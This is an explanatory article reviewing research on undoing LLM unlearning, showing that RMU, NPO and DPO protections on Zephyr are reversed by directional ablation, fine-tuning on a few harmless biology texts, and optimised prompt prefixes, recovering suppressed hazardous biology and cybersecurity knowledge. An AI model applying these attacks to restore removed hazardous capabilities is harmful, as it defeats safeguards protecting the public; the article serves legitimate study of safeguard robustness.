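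RMU's 14-point lead over DPO under directional ablation is far too large to be due to chance, but its 3.6-point lead under pruning could be. When the team repeated the experiments with the chat markers in place, RMU and DPO were effectively tied after fine-tuning (60.3% and 60.7%), and the optimised prompt recovered slightly more from NPO (49.4%) than from DPO (47.8%). The other comparisons kept their order.

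Łucki and colleagues also tuned the prompt search to RMU but used a more general version against NPO and DPO. The RMU version concentrated on the layers that the method edits and gave more weight to early tokens, where RMU's noise begins. They might have recovered more from NPO if they had put the same effort into studying it.

The protections also lowered MMLU scores by very different amounts: 1 point for RMU, 6 for NPO and more than 8 for DPO. DPO also reduced performance in neighbouring subjects. The team's DPO model scored only 28.6% on WMDP's chemistry questions, although its hazardous training questions came from biology papers. The corresponding NPO model scored 37.0%, and Li and colleagues had measured 45.8% for RMU. A lighter round of DPO that did less damage might well have been easier to undo, in which case RMU would compare more favourably.

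The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's heading. On Zephyr, RMU took fewer resources than DPO, was more selective, and hid answers better from someone who only read the activations. It generally protected less well against an attacker who could change the model. A developer releasing weights would gain no tamper resistance by choosing RMU over this kind of refusal training.

### Does NPO unlearn more deeply?

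Łucki and colleagues write that NPO "shows signs of deep unlearning" and suggest that gradient ascent may be a promising way to remove hazardous knowledge from weights. They add that their version harms general ability more, and propose combining it with methods that act on activations, such as RMU.

NPO's effect on the target subject appears to be harder to reverse than DPO's, and probably not only because NPO damaged the model. DPO lowered MMLU scores further, yet more biology knowledge was recovered from the DPO model.

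It is much less clear that the knowledge is gone. Directional ablation lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so the attack damaged the model while unlocking it, which may explain some of the missing biology score. Even a perfect attack might not reach 64.4% on a model that had already lost 6 points of general knowledge. The team also trained NPO for longer than DPO and in larger steps, so the greater resistance might come from a larger change to the weights rather than from the NPO loss itself. A comparison with equally intensive DPO training would help settle this.

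The cybersecurity results are hard to square with a general advantage for NPO. Five forget-set samples brought both the NPO and the DPO model to 40.0%, against 42.6% for the original. The optimised prompt brought them to 37.0% and 36.7%, and pruning did almost nothing to either. Only the logit lens separated them cleanly, with 29.6% for NPO and 39.2% for DPO. (Directional ablation wrecked the cybersecurity NPO model altogether, sending its MMLU score to 25.6%, so that result says little about what the model knew.)

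The most direct evidence that unlearning did not remove the knowledge comes from fine-tuning on the retain set. Ten samples closed about two thirds of NPO's gap in biology, and a thousand closed all of it. NPO slowed recovery, which has some value as tamper resistance, but most of the knowledge was apparently still in the weights.

### How far the results reach

All the main experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, Zephyr. Li and colleagues had published Zephyr as one of their own examples of successful unlearning, so recovering knowledge from it is direct evidence against RMU, despite the reliance on one model. The evidence for the ranking of RMU, NPO and DPO is weaker, because the ranking is a general claim about methods but is based on one trained model per method and subject. The results table gives no range across repeated training runs, so readers cannot tell how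 much of the ranking is due to chance variation in training.

The conclusions also rely heavily on the biology results. In cybersecurity, the original model scored only 42.6%, and unlearning lowered that to 27.7% with RMU, 32.7% with NPO and 33.5% with DPO. Because NPO and DPO lowered the score by less than 10 points, estimates of the share recovered are very imprecise. The estimates for RMU are steadier because the score fell further, and they agree with the biology results. Fine-tuning, directional ablation and pruning each recovered between 93% and 95% of the points lost with RMU.

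The study measured recovery by multiple-choice score. With some optimised prompts, this score rose although the model's written answers remained unusable. The score is enough to judge whether the weights still contain information, but it is a poor guide to how much practical help an attacker regains.

### Why black-box tests are not enough

Before any attack, the three protected models scored between 27.9% and 29.9% on biology. DPO scored slightly lower than the other two, but the scores were too close to justify preferring one model. Directional ablation then raised the scores to 64.7% for RMU, 50.7% for DPO and 45.1% for NPO, which showed that the original scores did not reflect how much each model still knew.

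Łucki and colleagues conclude that black-box evaluation is insufficient for unlearning, because it can test a model's behaviour but not whether knowledge has been removed. They cite a concurrent black-box study in which Doshi and Stickland failed to elicit knowledge that the white-box attacks later recovered.

White-box access alone would not have solved the problem, however. Li and colleagues' probes and their GCG attack both used the model's internals, and both suggested that RMU worked, but neither was designed around the way RMU blocks an answer. Computer security researchers call an attack built for a particular defence "adaptive", and they have long treated such attacks as the proper test. The enhanced prompt search, for example, is an adaptive version of the GCG attack that had failed against RMU.

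When users can reach a model only through a company's interface, black-box tests resemble what most attackers can do. These tests can still miss a prompt that someone found with white-box access to a copy of the model. Finding the prefix that raised RMU's biology score to 53.9% required access to the model's internals, but using it only requires typing it into a prompt.

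## Removing a direction from the model's activations

Łucki and colleagues took directional ablation, their most effective attack on RMU, from research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They ran each model on harmful and harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This "difference in means" is a vector pointing from typical harmless activations toward typical harmful ones. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers deleted that direction from the residual stream, and refused harmless requests too when they added it. Scores on general benchmarks changed little.

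Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, although the safety-related ones lie close together. But deleting one well-chosen direction is still enough to switch off most refusals, so these findings don't make refusal training a more secure safeguard.

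### The vector that RMU adds

In July 2024 Andy Arditi, the first author of the refusal paper, and Bilal Chughtai spent a few days examining RMU with the same tools. They ran a handful of hazardous prompts through the original Zephyr and the public RMU version and compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. The two models began to differ sharply at the output of layer 7, where RMU's forget loss applies, and the length of the activation vector also jumped there.

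They concluded that RMU adds a large, nearly constant vector to the model's activations on hazardous text and does almost nothing on other text, as one would expect from its loss.

A constant vector is easy to estimate. When the original and RMU models are given the same prompts, subtracting the original model's average activation from the RMU model's cancels most of the prompts' contribution and leaves the added vector. Arditi and Chughtai estimated one vector for biology and another for cybersecurity, and removed both directions at once.

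### How directional ablation works

Let a be an activation vector and û a vector of length 1 that points in the unwanted direction. Directional ablation replaces a with

a′ = a − (a·û)û

The dot product a·û, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far a extends along û. The formula subtracts û times this number from a.

Suppose activations have three entries, û is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a token's normal activation is (2, 1, 3). RMU adds 50 units of û, or (30, 40, 0), which gives (32, 41, 3). The dot product of this with û is 0.6 × 32 + 0.8 × 41 = 52. The attacker subtracts 52 units of û, or (31.2, 41.6, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3). This removes the noise without the attacker having to know how large it was.

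The result differs from the original (2, 1, 3) because that vector already extended 2 units along û before RMU added 50 more, and ablation removed all 52. Ablating the unedited activation would also give (0.8, −0.6, 3). Directional ablation therefore removes the added vector completely, but it also removes any real content along the same direction.

The loss is serious when activations have three entries but usually small when they have 4,096, as Zephyr's do. *Beyond Forgetting* includes a proof that a random direction in a space that large is almost perpendicular to any given concept's direction. By its formula, the chance of a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below -0.1 is about 3 in a billion. The proof assumes every direction is equally likely, but RMU draws each entry of its vector from between 0 and 1 (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025), so every entry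 is positive. RMU's vector could therefore overlap more with a concept whose entries are mostly positive. The damage still seems slight, since the ETH Zurich ablation left the RMU model's MMLU score almost unchanged.

Ablation can only help if the activations on hazardous tokens still differ from one another once the noise is removed. If RMU's forget loss had reached zero, they would be identical. Łucki and colleagues measured similarities above 0.8 between tokens, which still allows a good deal of content to survive. If each vector is the sum of the same noise and content that is unrelated from token to token but equal in size, then at a similarity of 0.8 the content makes up a fifth of the squared length.

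### A shallow part and a deeper part

Arditi and Chughtai deleted the two directions at every layer so that later layers could not write them back. They noted that an attacker can get the same effect by editing the weights so that no layer can write in those directions. Anyone with an open-weight model could save and share the edited copy.

The ablated model wrote coherent text on hazardous subjects again, but its answers often differed from the original model's. On one question about influenza, the original gave a specific answer, the RMU version produced gibberish, and the ablated version replied fluently that no answer was known. Ablation might have restored the model's fluency but not its knowledge.

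The benchmark can distinguish recovered knowledge from recovered fluency, because a fluent model that knew nothing would still score only about 25% by guessing. Ablation recovered about 71% of the gap in biology and 45% in cybersecurity, so it restored a good deal of knowledge too.

The two researchers interpreted the result as evidence that RMU has a shallow part and a deeper part. The shallow part is the added vector, which is easy to remove. They attributed the rest of the gap to the deeper part, which kept the knowledge inaccessible even after the vector was removed.

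They also suggested how the deeper part might arise. A neuron in a feed-forward layer has one set of weights that determines when it fires and another that determines what it writes to the residual stream. RMU changes only the second set. Neurons that fire on hazardous text presumably used to write something useful there, and RMU may have retrained them to write noise. Deleting the noise would not restore the useful output. Arditi and Chughtai's preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

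If they were right, RMU would have removed some knowledge, since overwriting those output weights would have destroyed whatever was stored there. But recovery may also be incomplete because the attack was imperfect. The score after an attack is only a lower bound on the knowledge left in the weights, and a better attack could raise it.

### A separate direction at every layer

In the better attack, Łucki and colleagues ran the original and protected models on multiple-choice questions generated from the forget set, and computed the difference between the two models' mean activations at the output of every layer. They then removed each layer's direction from the protected model's activations at that layer while it answered the benchmark. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) describe this as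 projecting out the offset that unlearning introduced, and use it to test models trained to avoid toxic language.

With a separate direction removed at each layer, the RMU model scored 64.7% on biology, compared with 64.4% for the original Zephyr. Łucki and colleagues report 54.2% for the earlier method of removing a single direction at all layers. That score closes about 70% of the gap between the RMU model and the original, which agrees with Arditi and Chughtai's figure. The 10-point improvement is more than five times its standard error. In cybersecurity, the share of the gap closed rose from 45% to 93%.

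This leaves very little for a deeper part to explain. Given sampling error, the true loss in biology could be about 3 points, or a tenth of the gap, compared with the nearly three tenths suggested by the single-direction result. The neurons may well have been repurposed, as Arditi and Chughtai proposed, but if so, the benchmark score hardly depended on their original outputs, perhaps because other neurons and the untouched later layers supplied the same information.

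Deleting the directions at layers 5, 6 and 7, the only layers that RMU edits, was enough for full recovery. Deleting only the direction at layer 7 gave 56.7%, close to the single-direction result. Recovery was probably incomplete because noise from layers 5 and 6 distorts what the next layers compute, and these distortions point in other directions, so deleting one direction at layer 7 leaves some of them in place. Łucki and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their directions also came from text in the benchmark's own format, which may account for part of the improvement.

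NPO and DPO spread their protection across more layers. Deleting a direction at any one layer raised their biology scores to 38% at most, well below the scores after ablation at all layers. Łucki and colleagues infer that every layer can detect dangerous inputs to some extent. Protection spread this way is harder to delete cleanly.

*Beyond Forgetting* independently tested ablation on close relatives of RMU. It trained four versions of Zephyr to add a fixed vector to hazardous activations. The vector was random in one version and represented truthfulness, sentiment or refusal in the others. Ablating a separate direction at each layer recovered between 96% and nearly 100% of the gap in biology accuracy between each version and the original model. Accuracy for the random-vector version rose from 26.8% to 62.8%, compared with 63.9% for the original.

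The same researchers also trained versions that delete a concept's direction from hazardous activations instead of adding a vector. In the three versions that used meaningful concepts, ablation recovered only 47% to 79% of the gap. We would expect this from the toy example, since ablation can remove something that was added but can't restore something that was deleted. The smaller recovery doesn't show that the knowledge was removed, either. Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples brought those three models to between 58.1% and 63.8%, which is faster than one would expect if they were learning the subject from nothing. The researchers acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge.

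### Why deleting a direction is strong evidence

Directional ablation only removes some of the information in the model's activations, without training the model or giving it hints or worked examples. Anything the model gets right afterwards must therefore come from the question and the weights, unless the choice of directions itself adds knowledge.

Unlike fine-tuning, ablation uses no new training data, so a critic can question only the directions. This makes the RMU result a very direct demonstration of suppression. The knowledge was in the released weights, and a fixed deletion at three layers was enough to let the model use it.

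### Could the directions carry the knowledge back in?

Łucki and colleagues computed their main directions partly from the original model, which still contains the hazardous knowledge, so the directions might reintroduce some of it. This concern is worth addressing because 32 directions of 4,096 numbers each contain about 131,000 in total, enough in principle to encode a fair number of facts.

It is implausible that the attack adds the answers to the model through those numbers, because each direction is an average over many questions and nobody adjusted it to raise the score. The attack makes the same deletion on all 1,273 benchmark questions, so it has no obvious way to favour option B on one question and option D on the next. Three directions were also enough for full recovery.

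A direct test would apply the attack to a model that had never been trained on the hazardous text, again using directions computed with the help of a model that had. If the score stayed near 25%, the test would rule out the possibility that the directions carry the knowledge into the attacked model. Neither Łucki and colleagues nor *Beyond Forgetting* reports this control, but both report experiments that bear on the objection.

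Łucki and colleagues repeated the attack without the original model. They subtracted the protected model's average activations on harmless text, either Wikipedia articles or MMLU questions, from its activations on hazardous questions. They discarded a few outlier tokens, such as the marker that opens every text, because Zephyr's activations on them are unusual enough to distort the averages. The table gives biology accuracy in percent after ablation.

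| Source of the comparison activations | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, hazardous questions | 64.9 | 45.7 | 56.1 |
| Protected model, MMLU questions | 54.6 | 42.2 | 56.1 |
| Protected model, Wikipedia articles | 52.5 | 49.4 | 47.8 |

The DPO figure in the first row is 5 points higher than in the paper's main results, so small differences in this table mean little. The RMU figures are clear enough to interpret, though. Ablation closed 66% to 72% of the gap without using the original model, so the recovered knowledge can only have come from the RMU model's own weights.

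Smuggling could explain at most the remaining 10 to 12 points, but a better explanation is that ablation deleted real information about biology along with RMU's noise. The directions came from comparing hazardous biology questions with Wikipedia articles, which differ in subject as well as in whether they trigger the noise, so the directions capture both differences. Ablating these directions lowered the RMU model's MMLU score to between 52% and 54%, while ablating the directions from the original model left it at 56.8%, which supports this explanation.

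*Beyond Forgetting* computed directions from cybersecurity text alone, using the original model for comparison, and then tested biology. With these directions removed, the version trained with a random vector scored 63.0%, practically the same as the 62.8% it reached with directions from biology text. An average over cybersecurity text could hardly contain answers about pathogens. The two subjects share the added noise in that model, and removing it restored almost the whole biology score.

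## Fine-tuning on a few unrelated examples

Fine-tuning requires much less skill with a model's internals than directional ablation does, and many people who download open-weight models already do it to adapt them to their own work. Łucki and colleagues tested how well their three protected Zephyr models withstood fine-tuning, and whether the training text had to contain anything about the unlearned subject to undo the protection.

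### Three sources of text

The team drew samples of 5 to 1,000 examples from three collections. The forget set contains the most information about hazardous biology, followed by the retain set of general biology papers, then a collection of Wikipedia articles on many subjects. The team trained the RMU model on running text, and the NPO and DPO models on four-option questions written from the same collections.

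The table shows how fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples changed accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. The last column gives the rise as a number of questions, out of 1,273.

| Protection | Before | After | Gap recovered | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% | about 400 |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% | about 370 |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% | about 300 |

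MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three models fully regained the original biology score.

The examples that Łucki and colleagues call unrelated contain no hazardous material, but they are still about biology. The team gives no figures for the Wikipedia runs, so the main result is about harmless text from a neighbouring subject, not arbitrary text.

### Could ten examples have taught the answers?

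Each of the ten general biology texts would have had to teach the RMU model about 40 answers to account for its 400 additional ones. The other two models were fine-tuned on ten examples, each a single question with its answer. Even if all ten had matched benchmark questions, they would have accounted for only ten of the 300 or more additional correct answers, so the rest must have come from knowledge already in the weights.

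Fine-tuning on ten such questions could teach a model to pick an option again instead of refusing, but that alone would not raise its score above chance.

The same reasoning is weaker for the forget set. It includes papers that the question writers worked from, so one abstract could answer a benchmark question and hint at the answers to several others. Five abstracts still can't plausibly contain 400 answers, yet training on five brought the RMU model to 62.4%. But the argument weakens as the sample grows, because a model trained on 1,000 hazardous abstracts may learn a good part of the subject from them. For the forget set, Łucki and colleagues rely instead on how quickly the score rises, which they consider out of proportion to the amount of data.

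Comparing the harmless and hazardous examples gives another reason to think the models were not learning biology. Fine-tuning on ten harmless examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on five hazardous ones for RMU (61.6% and 62.4%) and DPO (57.0% and 57.3%), and better for NPO (52.7% and 47.4%). The sample sizes differ, so this is not a clean test, but hazardous text should have had a clear advantage if its content were what mattered.

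### The Carnegie Mellon study

A few months earlier, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) had reported a similar effect in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* and named it "benign relearning". The name is a little misleading because they took care to keep the answers out of the training text, so the effect is mostly recovery.

To test hazardous knowledge, the researchers chose 15 WMDP questions that an unlearned model could no longer answer and found public articles on related subjects. A GPT model then wrote paragraphs of general background, and a filter discarded any that contained an answer. After fine-tuning on these paragraphs, the model answered 70 questions without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 rated its answers from 1 to 10. In one set of runs, the original Zephyr averaged 5.92. A version unlearned with NPO rose from 1 before fine-tuning to 5.08 after it, and a version unlearned with gradient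 ascent rose from 1.67 to 5.2. The ratings depend partly on fluency and relevance, so they are weaker evidence of correct facts than a multiple-choice score.

Their experiment with invented authors has a control that the WMDP experiments lack. They trained a small model, Phi-1.5, on the profiles of these invented authors, unlearned ten of them, and then fine-tuned it on material that named only one book by each of the ten. When asked for the other books, the model gave correct titles in up to 40% of cases. A copy of Phi-1.5 that had never seen the profiles got none right after the same fine-tuning. The test covered only ten authors, and success fell to 20% with longer fine-tuning, when the model began to imitate the new text too closely. But the titles are fictional, so the difference between the two models is hard to explain unless the unlearned one kept the titles from its first training.

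RMU behaved differently from the other methods. Hu and colleagues' fine-tuning raised an RMU model's multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% for the original model. The score for its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers just repeated one token. The team then set the corrupted layer's weights to zero before fine-tuning, which lowered the multiple-choice score to 40.3% but raised the written score to 4.84. Most of the ability to write about the subject had therefore survived outside the corrupted layer, and light fine-tuning alone had left enough noise in that layer to disrupt long answers.

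The same weakness appears in models other than Zephyr. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied a modest relearning attack to unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and the RMU version regained 27 points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Some other versions regained very little, but mainly because unlearning had already severely damaged their general behaviour, so low recovery is reassuring only if the model still works.

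### How closely the text must resemble the lost material

How much fine-tuning reverses unlearning depends on the text used. Hu and colleagues tested a model unlearned with gradient ascent, which scored 24.7% on WMDP questions. Fine-tuning on general background in English raised its score to 47.8%, and similar text in German raised it to 43.8%, but gibberish raised it only to 25.1%. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) extended this to more data and found that all its harmless texts reversed unlearning to some degree, and that those overlapping more with the forget set had a greater effect.

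In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute that the topic of the fine-tuning text is what drives recovery. They point out that the collections in *BLUR* differ in size, so a model trained for one pass through a larger collection received more updates. When they gave every collection the same number of updates and took the best result during training, closely related text lost most of its advantage. On a Harry Potter benchmark, even placeholder Latin worked about as well as text about the books. However, they measured recovery by how much the wording of an answer overlapped with the original model's answer, and this overlap can rise when a model merely becomes more fluent.

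Their own experiment is more convincing. They made a model unlearn invented authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by fine-tuning on two kinds of text. One consisted of other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test questions. The questions about different authors consistently recovered more, and in one setting the questions about the same authors recovered nothing. This is surprising because questions about an author's birthplace often contain the name that the model was supposed to have lost.

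Sentence form matters in that dataset, where questions and answers follow rigid templates. It can't fully explain the WMDP results, since German paragraphs don't resemble English multiple-choice questions. In the ETH Zurich experiment, shared form may have helped the NPO and DPO models recover knowledge, because their fine-tuning examples had the same four-option layout as the test. The RMU model's fine-tuning data was running text, so a shared question format can't explain its recovery, although general biology papers resemble hazardous ones in style.

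Other results also suggest that not all text works. *Beyond Forgetting* reports that a few examples from the forget set or from related material fully restored the lost knowledge in its RMU-like models, but irrelevant examples did not. This is consistent with the ETH Zurich result if general biology counts as related. In tests using invented authors, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that retain-set text alone was a weaker attack than a mixture of forget-set and retain-set text. The text that works is therefore better described as "harmless" than as "unrelated".

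### A thin layer over intact knowledge

The first proposed explanation is that unlearning makes only a shallow change to the model, like the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues described, and that further fine-tuning removes it. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of gradient ascent in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026. They argue that gradient ascent takes the model along a new path, rather than back through its original training, and leaves most of its internal representations unchanged.

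This could work on RMU because general biology papers contain some of the vocabulary that triggers the noise, which makes the model bad at predicting the next token. Ordinary training penalises bad predictions, and the easiest way to improve them is to reduce the noise. That does not require changing the weights that hold facts about pathogens. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text would reduce the noise less, because RMU's training used Wikipedia articles to keep the model's activations normal. This account is an inference that nobody has tested directly, but it may also explain why RMU worked less well with ordinary biology as its retain set.

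Hu and colleagues looked for the surviving knowledge in a toy experiment. They trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair. Next they fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". "Mark" became more likely after "Anthony", although it appeared nowhere in the new text, because unlearning had made both names unlikely without removing the association between them. The pair came back more often when the original lists had repeated it more. After the longest fine-tuning, the model produced it in every test if the lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and never if only once.

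Yoon and colleagues found something similar in full-sentence answers. Unlearning suppressed an answer's stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") more than it suppressed the name itself. Fine-tuning on questions about other authors then restored the phrasing, and the model began to produce the name again too. So unlearning had largely removed the model's tendency to start the answer, and much less of the answer's content.

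*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes the layer geometrically, as a change along the few directions in which activations vary most and which many texts share. In Llama-3.1-8B, relearning often reversed more than 90% of the movement along these directions. With some simplifying assumptions, the paper derives the share of the change along direction k that T steps of training reverse:

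share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−c × σₖ² × T)

σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a positive constant. If c × σₖ² is 0.3, ten steps reverse 95% of the change. For a direction with a hundredth of that variance, ten steps reverse only 3%.

This would help explain why training on harmless text works, since harmless text shares the high-variance directions with hazardous text. The experiments support this only indirectly, because the attacker trained on part of the forget set rather than on harmless text. The theory also predicts that RMU's changes should last if they are moved to the low-variance directions. On cybersecurity questions, doing this alone lowered the score after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Combined with another technique, it lowered the score from 50.5% to 43.3%. The geometry is probably only part of the explanation.

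*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers another theory, in which training on one text also changes the probabilities of others that the model processes similarly, so training on related text revives lost answers. The theory covers only knowledge that a model acquired in fine-tuning. Models learn hazardous biology in pretraining, so the theory is at most suggestive here.

### Evidence from models that researchers can retrain

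If the layer is thin, the unlearned model's weights should also lie close to the original's. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, checked this with image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain without the forget set. Several unlearning methods lowered a classifier's accuracy on a forget set of unusual airplane pictures to about 50%, the same as for a retrained model. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised many of the unlearned models' accuracy on those pictures to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%.

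This is the clearest demonstration that harmless fine-tuning can revive what a model learned from particular examples, because both models received the same treatment and only one had been trained on the pictures. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that models whose weights had moved further from the original resisted recovery better. It is less certain that this holds for language models, since *Distance Is Not Enough* argues that distance alone does not predict how well they resist recovery.

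The retrained model is essential to the test. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) repeated the comparison on models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between entities. Even the retrained model recovered some of the missing facts after fine-tuning, presumably because some links follow from others. Many biology facts also follow from others, so a small rise after fine-tuning on general biology would be weak evidence that the unlearned knowledge was still in the model. A rise of 32 points after ten texts is much harder to explain this way.

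### A sharp loss surface

The second explanation is that the weights have to change very little. The model's loss on hazardous text can be pictured as the height of a landscape, where each location is a setting of the weights. Unlearning moves the model to a high point, where it predicts such text badly. If that point is a narrow spike, small changes to the weights in many directions bring the loss back down, and fine-tuning on almost any data changes the weights slightly.

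Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, plotted this landscape around an NPO version of Zephyr by moving its weights along two random directions. The loss was high at the unlearned model and fell steeply around it. A plot in two directions can easily mislead when a model has billions of weights, so their next experiment, which changed the sharpness and tested whether recovery changed with it, matters more.

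To do so they used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains for the worst case within a small distance ρ of the current weights instead of for those weights alone. In its simplest approximation, the quantity to minimise becomes

forget loss + ρ × slope of the forget loss

The forget loss here is low when unlearning has worked, and the slope is the length of its gradient. Suppose ρ is 0.1. A model with a forget loss of 1.0 and a slope of 5 scores 1.5, while one with a forget loss of 1.1 and a slope of 0.5 scores 1.15. The second model is better by SAM's measure because its slope is much smaller, even though it has unlearned slightly less.

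Both the plain NPO model and the SAM version answered 26% of the biology questions correctly before any attack. After fine-tuning on 20 forget-set examples, the plain model scored 43% and the SAM version 30%. After 60 examples, the plain model scored 63% and the SAM version 55%. The SAM version also resisted the attack better when the 60 examples were news articles, school mathematics problems or sentences from film reviews.

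Reducing sharpness slowed recovery even with harmless data, which is reasonable evidence that sharpness affects the speed of recovery. Sharpness does not explain all of the recovery, because the flatter model still lost most of its protection. The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. In *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), the same kind of smoothing cut the accuracy regained from 13.1 to 8.3 points for one unlearning method, but only from 8.6 to 8.5 for another.

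The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the knowledge was suppressed rather than erased. A small, undirected change to the weights could not write hundreds of facts into a model, so a sharp surface helps an attacker only if the knowledge is still there. Sharpness describes how close the modified model is to the working one, and the thin layer describes what separates them.

### Undoing the protection by accident

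The ten-example experiment suggests that someone could undo unlearning by accident. Suppose a teacher downloads an unlearned model and fine-tunes it on a few hundred general biology questions to make a tutor for her students. This is almost exactly what Łucki and colleagues did with the retain set, and it would probably have a similar effect. She has no reason to test the tutor on questions about pathogens, and its general scores would not show the change. If she shares her version, everyone who downloads it gets a model with most of the unlearning undone, still accompanied by the original developer's description of its safeguards.

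The usual way of customising a model may make this more likely. Most hobbyists use LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The ETH Zurich team also used it. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA recovered unlearned material faster and more fully than training all the weights.

A company that offers fine-tuning through an interface can at least inspect the data its customers submit. Yoon and colleagues doubt that this will suffice, because harmless data with the right sentence form would pass a filter that screens for dangerous topics. Rejecting all general biology data would turn away many legitimate customers. The RMU team suggests repeating the unlearning after each customer's fine-tuning, but this works only while the company keeps the weights.

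Refusal training would not avoid the problem, since ten harmless examples also closed 80% of the DPO model's gap. The risk depends on what the user trains on. There is good evidence of it when users customise a model for biology or neighbouring subjects, but much less when they adapt one to write poetry or answer billing questions.

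## Changed prompts

Directional ablation and fine-tuning both require control of the model itself. Someone using a chatbot on a company's website controls only the prompt, and Li and colleagues designed RMU largely to keep hazardous knowledge from such users. A prompt that restored the knowledge would therefore defeat RMU's main purpose. If the prompt did not contain the answers, it would also be good evidence that RMU had suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it.

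### Why standard prompt search failed against RMU

Li and colleagues had failed to break RMU with GCG, the automated prompt search, and Dang and colleagues had reported the same. GCG aims for the wrong kind of reply. It also depends on estimating which changes to a prompt would make that reply more likely, and Łucki and colleagues point out that RMU's noise disrupts this search. When the noise dominates the activations, small changes in wording make little difference to the reply, so the search has almost nothing to guide it and would fail whether or not the weights still held the answers.

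GCG also normally adds its text after the question. In a language model, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so text added after the question can't remove noise that the question has already triggered. Putting the text first can change how the model processes the question and may prevent the noise.

### One prefix for many questions

Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU and found prefixes that worked across the benchmark. The best one raised the RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9%, which is about 300 more correct answers out of 1,273. Prefixes for the other two models, NPO and DPO, added about 210 and 270 correct answers, respectively.

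The prefixes can't have supplied those answers. The search used only six benchmark questions, so even a prefix that encoded all six answers would account for only half a percentage point. The prefix is also the same for every question, like the directions in the ablation attack.

A prompt prefix alone recovered about 70% of the RMU model's lost score. This undermines the main argument for unlearning as a defence against jailbreaks, which was that a jailbroken model is harmless if the knowledge is gone. However, searching for such a prefix requires access to the model's internals, so a customer of a private model might never find one. Shankar and colleagues write that no standard benchmark yet tests unlearned models against attackers who know the unlearning method and adapt to it.

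### Fluent answers and correct answers

Łucki and colleagues also noticed that some prefixes easily restored the RMU model's fluency, so that it would discuss WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes that scored highest on the benchmark did not necessarily restore usable conversation.

The results probably split because the two tasks require different things. To answer a benchmark question correctly, the model only has to give the right letter a higher probability than the other three immediately after the question. A written answer is dozens or hundreds of tokens long, and each technical term in it can trigger the noise again. A prefix might suppress the noise long enough for one letter but not for a paragraph. Conversely, a model can write fluently about a subject without being able to recall the specific facts.

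A tester who sees a confident, fluent reply about a pathogen therefore can't assume that the knowledge has returned without checking the facts.

### Rewording and worked examples

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried simpler prompt changes that need no access to the model's internals. They tested RMU and LLMU, each on both Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other text. In some tests they put five multiple-choice questions with answers on another subject, such as law or physics, before the real question. In others they reworded the question as a poem, removed its jargon or translated it.

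Doshi and Stickland report increases of more than tenfold, the largest all from Llama with LLMU. Its cybersecurity score rose from 1.0% to 17.8%, and its biology score from 3.0% to 37.4%. Scores can be as low as 1% because they required the model to answer with a letter and counted anything else as wrong. A model that guessed on every question would score 25%, so a large relative increase can simply mean that the model has started answering again.

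Their figures for accuracy on answered questions help separate the two effects. The table gives percentages for the WMDP biology questions. Dividing overall accuracy by accuracy when answered gives the share of questions answered.

| Model | Original score | Unlearned score | Score with best prompt | Share answered | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 66.3 | 18.5 | 25.4 | 27 → 76 | 68.9 → 33.3 |
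| Zephyr, RMU | 66.3 | 14.6 | 29.3 | 37 → 91 | 39.1 → 32.1 |
| Llama, LLMU | 71.0 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 5 → 77 | 59.4 → 48.6 |
| Llama, RMU | 71.0 | 10.8 | 21.3 | 36 → 70 | 29.6 → 30.4 |

Llama with LLMU did regain access to real knowledge. With the best prompt, it answered about three quarters of the questions and got nearly half of those right, far more than it would by guessing. Similarly, the model answered about 38% of the cybersecurity questions and got 46.8% of those right, which is close to the original model's overall accuracy.

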